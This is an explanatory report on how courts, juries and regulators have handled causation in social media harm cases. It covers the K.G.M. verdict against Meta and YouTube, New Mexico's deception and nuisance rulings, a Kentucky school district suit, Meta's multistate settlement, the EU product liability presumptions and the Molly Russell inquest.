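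The settlement with the states may produce some of the missing evidence. It requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, restrict their access at night and offer them a chronological feed. Teenagers who choose that feed will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The defaults are more promising because they end at adulthood, so researchers could compare users just below and just above that age. An independent auditor will have access to the raw data, but according to an expert Bansal and Hendrix interviewed, the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outside researchers and future plaintiffs may never see them.

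## The K.G.M. trial and one plaintiff's injury

The companies' surveys and experiments are evidence about users in general, but a jury in an individual case has to decide what happened to one of them. K.G.M., a 20-year-old from Chico, California, was the first plaintiff to have a jury decide this. ByteDance and Snap settled with her before the trial, so it concerned only Instagram and YouTube. Causation was central from the outset, according to an attorney analysis by Thomson Reuters (2026). The dispute was over whether the platforms' design or her own life and background had injured her.

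### What she said the apps did to her

K.G.M. began using YouTube at 6. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using Instagram at 9, while Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives her age as 11. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". She withdrew from her friends and family, and found it hard to concentrate at school because she wanted to be looking at her feeds.

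She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a condition in which a person is preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. She also blamed the apps for anxiety and self-harm. In testimony before and during the trial, she connected some of this to particular features:

| Feature | Her testimony | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's autoplay | It contributed to her addiction | How much less she would have watched without it |
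| TikTok's endless scroll | It made the app addictive and interfered with her sleep | What else was keeping her awake |
| Likes | She ran to the bathroom at school to check them | Whether she cared about the count or about what her friends thought of her |
| Beauty filters | She used them while continually comparing herself with others | Whether the filters led to the body dysmorphia or the other way around |

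The testimony about sleep fits the design theory best, but it concerned TikTok, which was no longer a defendant. The evidence about filters was easier for jurors to see. K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted Mark Zuckerberg with a 35-foot collage of hundreds of selfies she had posted to Instagram, many of them filtered. The collage proved that she had heavily used a tool Meta supplied during the years she struggled with her body image, but not that she would have liked her face better without it.

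Expert testimony had to connect K.G.M.'s use of the apps to her illness. In its November 2025 pretrial ruling, the Los Angeles Superior Court reasoned that a jury could find causation against Snap because K.G.M. had used Snapchat and because the psychiatrist Kara Bagot thought its features could cause harms like hers. That evidence is enough to get a case to trial, but it mainly supports general causation. K.G.M. also needed an expert who could explain why the apps were a likely cause of her own illness.

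The warning claim rested largely on K.G.M.'s mother, who testified that she learned of the dangers from an episode of *60 Minutes* long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that had she known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Parents can easily believe this in hindsight, and jurors might doubt that a household in trouble would have acted on a warning. But if they believed her, a warning would have kept K.G.M. from both the endless feed and the posts in it, so they would not have to separate the effects of the two, which was the hardest problem in the design claim.

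### What else was happening in her life

The companies' lawyers emphasized medical records indicating that K.G.M. had suffered emotional and physical abuse at home. They also blamed her family relationships and disabilities, according to *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* (Batt, 2026). A social media post reproduced in *#Addiction* (Brown, 2026) alleges that K.G.M. had faced criticism of her weight at home. If true, this would be an obvious rival explanation for body dysmorphia.

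Timing did little to distinguish between these explanations. She encountered domestic violence as a young child and was on YouTube by the age of 6, so she had no long period of being healthy while exposed to only one of the two. She testified that she still uses social media, Good Morning America reported, so the jury also could not see how she fared after quitting for good.

Brown argues that causation could "just as likely" have run the other way, with a girl turning to social media because of her problems at home and at school. That is plausible, but it would not necessarily clear the companies. A girl might open Instagram to get away from an argument and still be there at 2 a.m. partly because the feed never ended.

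Meta told the jury that none of K.G.M.'s therapists had identified social media as "the cause" of her problems. That point is weaker than it sounds because she did not have to prove that social media was the only cause. Michigan Public reports that her own therapist never documented social media use as a factor at all. This is a bigger problem for her case, because notes made during treatment are usually more trustworthy than memories recalled during a lawsuit. But psychiatrists have no agreed diagnosis of social media addiction, and a therapist who did not ask about a child's phone would have had nothing to record.

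YouTube's data showed that she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos, since the feed's launch in 2020. If that figure is right, YouTube's endless scroll is unlikely to have done her much harm. But the figure covers only Shorts, so it leaves out autoplay and the rest of her childhood use. She was about 14 when Shorts appeared and had already been using YouTube for about eight years. YouTube also pointed out that she used it less as she grew older.

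*Comments on the Jury Verdict* (Goldman, 2026) notes some evidence that social media had helped K.G.M. cope with her trauma. A design case compares the Instagram she used with one that lacked the negligent features, where she could presumably have found much of the same comfort. The point would be strong if the comparison were instead with a childhood without Instagram.

### From group data to one girl

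Group data rarely settle one person's case, because the formula for specific causation, (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk, gives the probability for a typical member of the group. With a relative risk of 1.5, there is only a 33 percent chance that heavy use caused the plaintiff's illness. A plaintiff with no other evidence would usually lose, because she needs a relative risk above 2, and few published associations between social media use and illness are that strong.

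The figure also depends on which group she belongs to. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board objected to the verdict partly because studies show that domestic abuse can make a child more vulnerable to mental illness, as Calvert reports. The effect of that vulnerability on the plaintiff's case could go either way. In this invented example, 40 of every 100 teenagers from abusive homes become ill even if they use social media lightly:

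| Effect of heavy use on teenagers from abusive homes | Ill per 100 heavy users | Chance that heavy use caused a given illness |
|---|---|---|
| Adds five cases | 45 | 11% |
| Raises the risk by half | 60 | 33% |
| More than doubles the risk | 85 | 53% |

In the first row, the abuse explains nearly everything. In the last, the abuse has made these teenagers so sensitive to heavy use that the app is more likely than not to have caused any given illness. California law helps the plaintiff in that case, because a careless defendant is liable for harming an unusually vulnerable person even if a healthier person would have escaped harm. But a study of teenagers in general can't show which row describes K.G.M.

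Clinical judgment is supposed to fill this gap. A psychiatrist takes a history, lists the plausible causes, and considers which fit the timing and nature of the symptoms. In terms of probability, the psychiatrist starts from the group figure and adjusts it. With a relative risk of 1.5, the odds that heavy use caused the illness start at 1 to 2. Suppose a girl's symptoms worsened whenever her use rose, and this pattern is three times as common among girls the apps made ill as among girls who would have been ill anyway. The odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent, which is enough for her to win.

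The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured how much more common that pattern is. An expert who says "three times" is relying on experience, and another expert with equal experience might say it is no more common. Jurors then have to decide whom to believe, so two reasonable juries could reach different verdicts on the same records.

K.G.M. also testified that her addiction had worsened her mental health struggles, and the formula does not account for that kind of harm. If abuse alone would have given a girl a score of 12 on a 27-point depression scale, and the apps raised it to 18, she can recover damages for the six extra points even though she would have been depressed either way. When ByteDance argued that K.G.M. had been ill before she used TikTok, Judge Kuhl replied that a jury had to decide whether TikTok had increased the harm.

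The calculation so far covers only use, and a design claim must also link that use to negligent design. Suppose a juror thinks it 70 percent likely that heavy use injured K.G.M. and, if it did, 70 percent likely that negligent design explains the use that injured her. The chance that both are true is 49 percent, just under what she needs. A juror who considered each step separately might find both proved and vote for her, while one who multiplied the probabilities would vote against her. The court asked the jurors whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, without attaching a percentage or asking them to use either method.

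### What the judge told the jurors

*A Landmark Tech Ruling and What Lies Ahead* (Calvert, 2026) quotes jury instructions that separated design from content. A company could not be liable for allowing third-party content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. It could be liable only for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of the platform. According to Calvert, jurors also heard the standard definition of a substantial factor and were told that a company could not escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor.

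The rule on recommendations matters most for the engagement objective, because a ranking model works by recommending posts and the jurors could not hold either company liable for that. They still heard a good deal about recommendations. According to the R Street Institute, K.G.M.'s lawyers described recommendation systems that continuously selected material to hold her attention, and Calvert lists "engagement-maximizing algorithms" among the features at issue.

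Jurors could use this evidence to understand why Meta built an endless feed or to decide whether Meta had been careless, but they could not award damages because the algorithm kept choosing videos that made K.G.M. hate her body. The verdict therefore does not establish that ranking for engagement hurt her through the posts it selected, even if some jurors believed it did.

News reports describe the instruction more broadly than the wording Calvert quotes. Huamani and Ortutay write that jurors "were told not to take into account the content" that K.G.M. had viewed. Taken literally, that would have hurt the companies too, because their main alternative explanation was that the posts, rather than the design, had harmed her. Under the wording Calvert quotes, jurors could not make a company pay for content, but they could still conclude that content, and not design, had made her ill.

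### Seven questions, answered yes

The jury of seven women and five men deliberated for more than 40 hours and returned its verdict on March 25, 2026. Only nine of the 12 had to agree on each claim. Ten sided with K.G.M. throughout, and the other two consistently disagreed.

The jury answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). In the first two answers, it found that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. In the other five, it found the elements of negligent failure to warn, including that the missing warning was a substantial factor in her harm. The jury also answered yes to every question on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

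The questions on the verdict form don't mention specific features. Four jurors might have blamed the endless feed, three the notifications and three the beauty filters, and all ten would have ticked the same box. The form doesn't separate K.G.M.'s injuries either, so it is impossible to know whether the jury thought Instagram had caused her body dysmorphia, deepened her depression, or both.

The verdict form does not contain the finding that Calvert attributes to the jury, that third-party content "was not what harmed her". A juror who thought the posts and the endless feed had together injured K.G.M. could properly have answered yes to every question.

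The jury set her compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* had lines for only those two companies, with none for TikTok, Snapchat, her family or her school, and the two figures had to add up to 100. The split therefore means that the jury held Meta more responsible than YouTube, not that it found Instagram had caused 70 percent of her illness.

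Jurors also found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same way, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube. One juror, Victoria, told reporters afterwards, "We wanted them to feel it." Punishment is a legitimate purpose of punitive damages, so this motive would be a problem only if anger at the companies had also influenced the jury's earlier decision about what made K.G.M. ill, and the vote doesn't show whether it did.

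Kuhl ruled that social media platforms are not products, so the product liability claims never reached the jury and K.G.M. won on negligence alone, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Many accounts of the verdict wrongly say that the jury found the apps to be defective products.

### Whether jurors could set the content aside

The companies doubted that the instruction had worked. At a June 4 hearing, they argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment prohibited the evidence about content that the jury had heard, according to Legaltech News' *Meta, YouTube Move to Toss $6M Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

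This objection is stronger here than it would be in most trials. When a judge tells jurors to disregard a stray remark, they have to set aside only one sentence. Jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to decide whether hours of scrolling had harmed a child, and it is hard to imagine those hours without imagining what was on the screen. The exhibits also mixed content with design. The selfies in Lanier's collage were both posts and evidence about filters, and every like K.G.M. checked in the school bathroom was a message from another user.

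Courts usually presume that jurors follow their instructions. The foreman, Matthew, said that they had "stuck to following the law", and their long deliberations suggest that they took the job seriously. But jurors who had quietly blamed the posts might say the same thing and deliberate just as long. The jury also answered yes to all 14 questions, so its answers don't show which evidence it accepted.

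A more detailed verdict form could have asked jurors about autoplay, notifications and endless scroll separately, and then whether K.G.M. would have suffered the same harm without them. The content might still have influenced the jurors, but they would at least have had to name a particular feature, and an appeals court could have seen which one.

### The June ruling and the appeals

In May, Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026) reports that Meta again blamed third-party content, and Hollingsworth LLP lists messages, likes and photos as Meta's examples. The companies also challenged the proof of specific causation. *Meta, Google challenge landmark addiction verdict, seek new trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that they relied on a concession by K.G.M.'s own expert about what was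 "impossible" to determine.

Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in a 26-page ruling on June 9. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including social media addiction, "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. According to Insurance Journal, she also noted that the jury had repeatedly been instructed not to consider content.

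"Substantial evidence" is a lenient standard. A judge asked to throw out a verdict must view the evidence in the winner's favor and uphold the verdict if a reasonable jury could have reached it. A California judge has more freedom to weigh the evidence herself when a party asks for a new trial, so Kuhl's refusal to order one is somewhat more favorable to K.G.M., though neither decision means that Kuhl would have voted with the ten jurors.

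Her phrase "regardless of the content" goes further than her reasoning in November, when she said that a company could be liable for a feature that drew a user into harmful content. The phrase seems right for lost sleep and plausible for constant checking, but it is much harder to accept for body dysmorphia, because K.G.M. testified that she was comparing her appearance with other people's. No one had observed her using a version of Instagram with the same features but different pictures, so the jury could only infer how she would have fared.

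Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes a separate finding that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harm its design features could do to minors. That finding could matter later because the damages form allowed an award if the jury found either negligent design or failure to warn. If the companies defeat only the design claim, K.G.M. can argue that the warning claim supports the award by itself. The companies would reply that the jury never divided the $6 million between the two claims.

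ABC News reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July, that YouTube filed one on July 13, and that both companies were expected to set out their arguments in later filings. Civil appeals in California usually take more than a year, so a decision before the second half of 2027 would be fairly quick.

The appeals court will ask only whether substantial evidence supports the jury's factual findings, but it will decide the Section 230 and First Amendment questions for itself. The companies therefore have a better chance on the law than on K.G.M.'s medical history. The broad wording of the verdict form could also help them. If the court decides that the law protects endless scroll but not notifications, it won't be able to tell whether ten jurors, or even nine, would have held Meta liable for the notifications alone.

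### The second Los Angeles case

A second jury might have shown whether K.G.M.'s result was typical. Goldman expected most or all of the other plaintiffs to have sources of trauma in their lives too, and he thought another jury might have decided even her case differently.

The next Los Angeles trial, originally due to begin in late July, concerned two teenagers who blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled beforehand. Jury selection began in the last week of October, and that Friday a lawyer for Meta told the judge that Meta had settled too, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap settled on November 2, Reuters reported.

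These settlements are not evidence about what made the teenagers ill. If going to trial means $2 million in legal costs and a 40 percent chance of losing $6 million, a company saves money on average by settling for anything under $4.4 million, even if it is sure its app harmed nobody. With thousands of similar cases waiting, it has a further reason to avoid another public loss.

The eating disorder claims would have been a harder test of the design theory than K.G.M.'s lost sleep, because pictures of other people's bodies are an obvious alternative explanation for an eating disorder. The companies would surely have asked the jury to blame those pictures.

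## Claims and laws with a different test of causation

K.G.M. had to prove that design had made one person ill. A state suing over deception does not have to prove that anyone fell ill. A school district has to prove what its students' social media use cost it, but not what made any one student depressed. New European Union rules will soon let judges presume part of what K.G.M. had to prove.

### What the New Mexico jury counted

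New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 for public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state's briefing on the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), attributes the harm to Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, "not user content". A jury heard the deception claims first, in February and March 2026, and found against Meta.

The Act sets a penalty for each violation, so the jurors had to count violations. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they did not know its alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

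This is a but-for test, but it goes only as far as a teenager's decision to use the app. None of the 75,000 had to be ill or identified. According to Meta's internal data, an average of 180,116 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024, so the jury's figure equals about 42 percent of a typical month's users. That seems generous, since fewer than 1 percent of teenagers turned on Instagram's optional reminder to take a break. Such low uptake gives little reason to think that two in five would have given up the app because of a warning, though some parents might have decided for them.

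ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health. The size of the penalty did not depend on such harm, and the judge had reserved most of the evidence of statewide harm for the second phase.

### A nuisance that the judge traced to engagement

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air. After a three-week trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6, 2026 that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*).

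Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. The comparison suits the state's evidence because a town can prove that smoke is making people ill without showing which sick residents would otherwise be well.

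Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate that 26 percent of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. That figure would be too low for an individual plaintiff with no other evidence to win. But the state can win with it, because a quarter of all depressed teenagers is a heavy burden on schools and clinics regardless of which teenagers are affected.

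Ward's estimate looks high compared with the results of experiments in which people quit social media. Suppose 30 percent of teenagers have symptoms of depression. If social media affects everyone equally and scores follow a bell curve, it would have to worsen the average score by about 0.24 standard deviations to account for 26 percent of those cases. The largest trials, which were short and did not study children, found that quitting improved scores by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. A severe effect on a vulnerable few could explain some of the gap, but so could causes that the survey did not ask about, since Ward could not adjust for them.

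Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively show that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had considered all the evidence together. He also found that Meta's critic of Ward had presented the data incompletely.

Ward's figures cover social media in general, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok daily than Instagram. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied on school officials who said that Instagram caused most of the trouble they saw. He also followed *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California lead paint case in which the court held that a company can be liable for a whole nuisance if it was a substantial factor in creating it. However, he considered Meta's market share when he set the payment, and he cut the state's 15-year plan to five years.

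His reasoning comes closer than any of the California rulings to blaming the engagement objective itself. He wrote that Meta's platforms create a nuisance "because their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that hurt teenagers. Even without the statistics, he considered it highly probable that this would lead to more anxiety, depression and lost sleep. Meta had acknowledged in an internal presentation from 2023 that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on algorithms, said Meta could optimize for educational goals instead, or ask users more often what they truly value.

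Yet Biedscheid ordered no change to the ranking objective. He found the state's requests vague and thought changing how the platforms display content would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He did not restrict endless scroll or autoplay either, for similar reasons and because restricting them only on Meta's apps would help its rivals.

These conclusions are hard to reconcile. Biedscheid had held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability because the state was suing over features, not third-party content. It is not obvious why the same statute should then bar an order to change those features. A judge may reasonably be more cautious about redesigning a feed than about awarding money, but an award can burden speech too. Meta has said it will appeal, and KANW (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take "months, if not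 years".

Biedscheid went further on recommendations of people, ordering Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger. In a 2019 test, Meta had found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse. The order forbids one output of a recommendation system without changing the system's objective. Causation is also easier to prove in these cases than in cases about depression, because a plaintiff could use a company's logs to show that its software recommended a particular girl to a particular man.

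### What social media cost one school district

The Breathitt County School District in rural Kentucky sued Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap for negligence and public nuisance. It claimed about $64,500 in expenses, including phone holders, monitoring software and damage from a TikTok challenge. It valued its staff's lost time at $2.2 million to $3.0 million.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's earlier rulings still allowed the district to blame weak age checks and parental controls, poor tools for limiting screen time, and obstacles to deleting an account. The companies relied on their entanglement argument that the district could not separate the effects of these features from the effects of the posts and the barred features.

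The judge rejected that argument in the *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Under Kentucky law, negligence must be a substantial factor in the harm. A plaintiff may prove this with circumstantial evidence that makes the cause probable, not merely possible. The district had evidence that the permitted defects encourage compulsive use, that its own students used the apps compulsively, and that its staff spent time dealing with the results. In one survey, 19.2 percent of its sixth graders said they checked social media "every couple of minutes". She thought a jury could infer the links between these facts.

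The inference is strongest for age checks. If TikTok had kept an 11-year-old off the app, she would have seen neither its posts nor its endless feed, so the district would not have to separate their effects. The inference is weaker for parental controls, which only 0.38 percent of young people's Instagram accounts used. The district would have to show that a better design would have persuaded many more parents to use them.

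The judge also held that the district did not have to divide its losses among features. Teachers had estimated in a survey how many minutes they lost to "social media" as a whole, and she left a jury to decide how much weight to give that estimate. This is a fair ruling before trial, but the survey cannot show how many of those minutes better age checks would have saved.

In failure-to-warn claims, Kentucky courts presume that people would have heeded a warning, and the company has to prove otherwise. This gave the district an advantage that K.G.M. did not have at her trial. The companies pointed out that the district still used social media to communicate with parents. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a warning might have led the district to restrict phones years earlier.

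No jury tested any of this, because all four companies settled in May. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports that Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube just over $2 million. The total was roughly nine times the district's highest estimate of its past losses, but less than half of the $60 million or more it wanted for future programs. More than 1,300 other districts have filed similar lawsuits, and the next trial, involving a Tucson district, is due in February 2027.

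### What Meta and the states agreed

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in August 2026. They accused it of designing features that drive excessive use, misleading the public about safety and collecting data from children under 13. Several of these claims do not require proof that anyone became ill. California's false advertising law prohibits statements that are likely to mislead, and the federal children's privacy law prohibits companies from collecting a child's data without a parent's consent.

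Meta settled on August 26 with those states and most of the others. Bansal and Hendrix report that $12 billion of the $17.1 billion maximum is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also cut teenagers' default daily limit from two hours to one and lengthen the overnight block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The agreement still needed court approval when the states announced it. Texas made a separate deal, and AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the combined total at about $18 billion.

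The settlement goes a little further than the New Mexico order on the features closest to content:

| Feature for users under 18 | New Mexico order | States' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking objective | No change | No change, but users can choose a non-personalized, chronological feed |
| Endless scroll | No change | No change |
| Autoplay | No change | Users can turn it off |
| Notifications | Mostly off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Off by default in the same hours |
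| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Time on the apps | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default |
| Access at night | No block | Blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. |

The optional chronological feed is the only settlement term that directly affects the ranking objective, and Meta can still rank for engagement for everyone who does not choose it. More teenagers may use it than used the reminder to take a break, because prompts will offer them the choice, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes*, and parents can make it the default, according to EPIC. Teenagers who switch will still be able to scroll endlessly.

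The settlement does not establish what caused anyone's illness. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury never reached a verdict. Federal rules of evidence generally bar later plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove that the underlying claim was valid. The amount is a poor measure of harm because civil penalties depend on the number of violations. Kentucky alone had said it would seek $40 billion, so Meta had reason to settle even if it expected to win.

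The new restrictions are not an admission by Meta that its apps caused harm, either. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to push the whole industry toward strict age verification and controls on children's use. A company might want its rivals to accept the same limits whether or not it believed its own apps had hurt anyone.

### Europe's presumptions of defect and cause

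The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. No court has applied it yet. A 1985 directive still covers older products, but software counts as newly marketed if its maker substantially modifies it. Instagram's next redesign might qualify, but a routine change to the ranking weights probably would not, unless it created or increased a danger the company had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

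The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software is a product under the directive, even when a company supplies it online and free of charge, but information is not. The EU's Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

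European courts will therefore have their own dispute about design and content. A girl who blames posts praising starvation would probably lose, but she would have a better claim if she blamed software that kept her online until 3 a.m. Either side could cite the directive, because the ranking model is software that selects information.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a plaintiff like New Mexico or Breathitt could not use it to recover its own costs. The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and refers courts to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. That classification includes depression, anorexia, body dysmorphia, and gambling and gaming disorders. Unhappiness and wasted time would not count, and compulsive use of social media might not count without another diagnosis,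 because social media addiction is not in the classification.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already obtain internal documents this way, but in much of Europe claimants have had few ways to get an opponent's records. In a case about an engagement objective, the important records would be those showing the goal metric, the weights and the results of tests on young users.

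The directive also requires courts to make certain presumptions, each of which the company may rebut:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
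| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a 15-year-old with diagnosed depression blames a feed that a company ranked for watch time. The malfunction rule would not help her, because the feed did what its engineers intended. The safety-rule presumption might help, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to minors and to mental well-being, but a court would have to decide whether that is a product safety requirement. If the company withheld its ranking records, the court would presume a defect but not a causal link. Depression also has too many causes to be typical of a ranking objective in the way that burns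 are typical of an overheating battery.

The last presumption fits her case best. The directive's preamble gives two examples of technical complexity: machine learning, and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She would probably meet the first condition, that proof is excessively difficult.

She would still have to show that the causal link is likely, and the directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the presumption would add little in a country that already uses that standard. The presumption would help considerably more in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true. She would also have to link her depression to the defect itself. If she calls the ranking objective the defect, evidence that heavy use makes teenagers ill would not be enough. The trials that changed feed rankings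 found no average improvement in well-being, so she might well fail to show this link with the published research.

She would have a clear advantage over an American plaintiff, whose case suffers when a company has not tested its designs for harm. Under the directive, once she shows that a causal link is likely, the company has to disprove it. The most convincing rebuttal would be a good experiment showing that teenagers fared no better under a different ranking objective, and a company that never ran one could lose because it lacks that evidence.

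## Deaths after recommended videos and chatbot conversations

K.G.M. complained of years of use, so no single post mattered much to her case. When a child has died, investigators look at what she saw on screen in her last days, and they may find one video or message that seems to explain the death. That makes the content look like the cause and the engagement objective seem incidental. The death also resulted directly from a person's act, usually the child's own, and the child, who could best describe how the app affected her, cannot testify.

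### When a later act breaks the chain

A family has to show that the child would have lived if the company had not been careless, and that the death was a foreseeable result of that carelessness. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. Judges call a later act a superseding cause if it was so unexpected that the company should not be held responsible for the death.

In California the defendant has to prove this defense. Under CACI 432, the standard jury instruction on third-party acts, a company must show that the other person acted after the company did, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual, that the company had no reason to expect it, and that the harm was different in kind from what could be expected from the company's own carelessness.

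Someone else's wrongdoing does not always meet that test. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was exactly the danger the contest created.

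Foreseeability is separate from the strength of the statistical link. Suppose that heavy use of an app triples a young man's chance of committing a mass shooting, from one in 10 million to three in 10 million. By the formula for specific causation, there is a 67 percent chance that the app was a but-for cause of any given mass shooting by a heavy user. But 9,999,997 in 10 million heavy users would not commit one, so a judge could still find the crime unforeseeable.

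Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause too, reasoning that the person chose it. Under California's main exception, from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a negligent defendant can be liable if it caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. A defendant that meant to cause serious distress can be liable without proof that the person lost this control. Another exception covers those with a duty to prevent suicide, such as hospitals and jailers. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man.

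*Tate* only partly fits the social media plaintiffs' theory. The plaintiffs say that compulsive use causes depression, but compulsive phone use is different from being unable to control a suicidal impulse. Courts in some states now ask only whether the suicide was foreseeable. A family could meet that test more easily, particularly against Meta, whose researchers asked teenagers in 2019 whether their suicidal thoughts began on Instagram.

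Bloomberg Tax's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (2026) argues that proximate cause is well suited to complex chains of events, and that judges handled similar problems in the tobacco cases. That is probably right for claims of depression, but tobacco plaintiffs did not have to explain a final act as deliberate as a suicide or a murder.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

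Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. The conclusion of her inquest in September 2022 remains one of the few official findings that connect a child's death to what a platform's algorithms showed the child.

Molly Russell was doing well at school before she became depressed, according to the coroner's conclusion, which PA News' *Molly Russell inquest* prints in full. He found that the algorithms sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. Some of the material romanticized self-harm, and some discouraged young people from talking to anyone who might have helped. He thought this material had likely worsened her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". He recorded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content",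 as he did not think it safe to record suicide.

English coroners ordinarily use the "more than minimal" test for causation, applied on the balance of probabilities. It sounds much like California's substantial-factor test, but an English coroner is not allowed to decide civil liability. The coroner at Molly's inquest did not have to ask whether Meta or Pinterest had been careless, or what Molly would have seen under a different ranking, and no statute required him to separate the algorithm from the posts.

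The coroner's finding therefore supports the claim that content and ranking together can contribute to a death. It does not show how much of the material Molly would have found by herself. According to the BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict*, the inquest saw only a small sample of the thousands of images that algorithms had served her. That sample could show how grim the images were, but not how many she would have seen in a chronological feed.

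Much of the dispute at the inquest was also about the posts themselves. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that Elizabeth Lagone, a Meta executive, believed the posts the family complained of were safe when Molly saw them. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that its site had not been safe.

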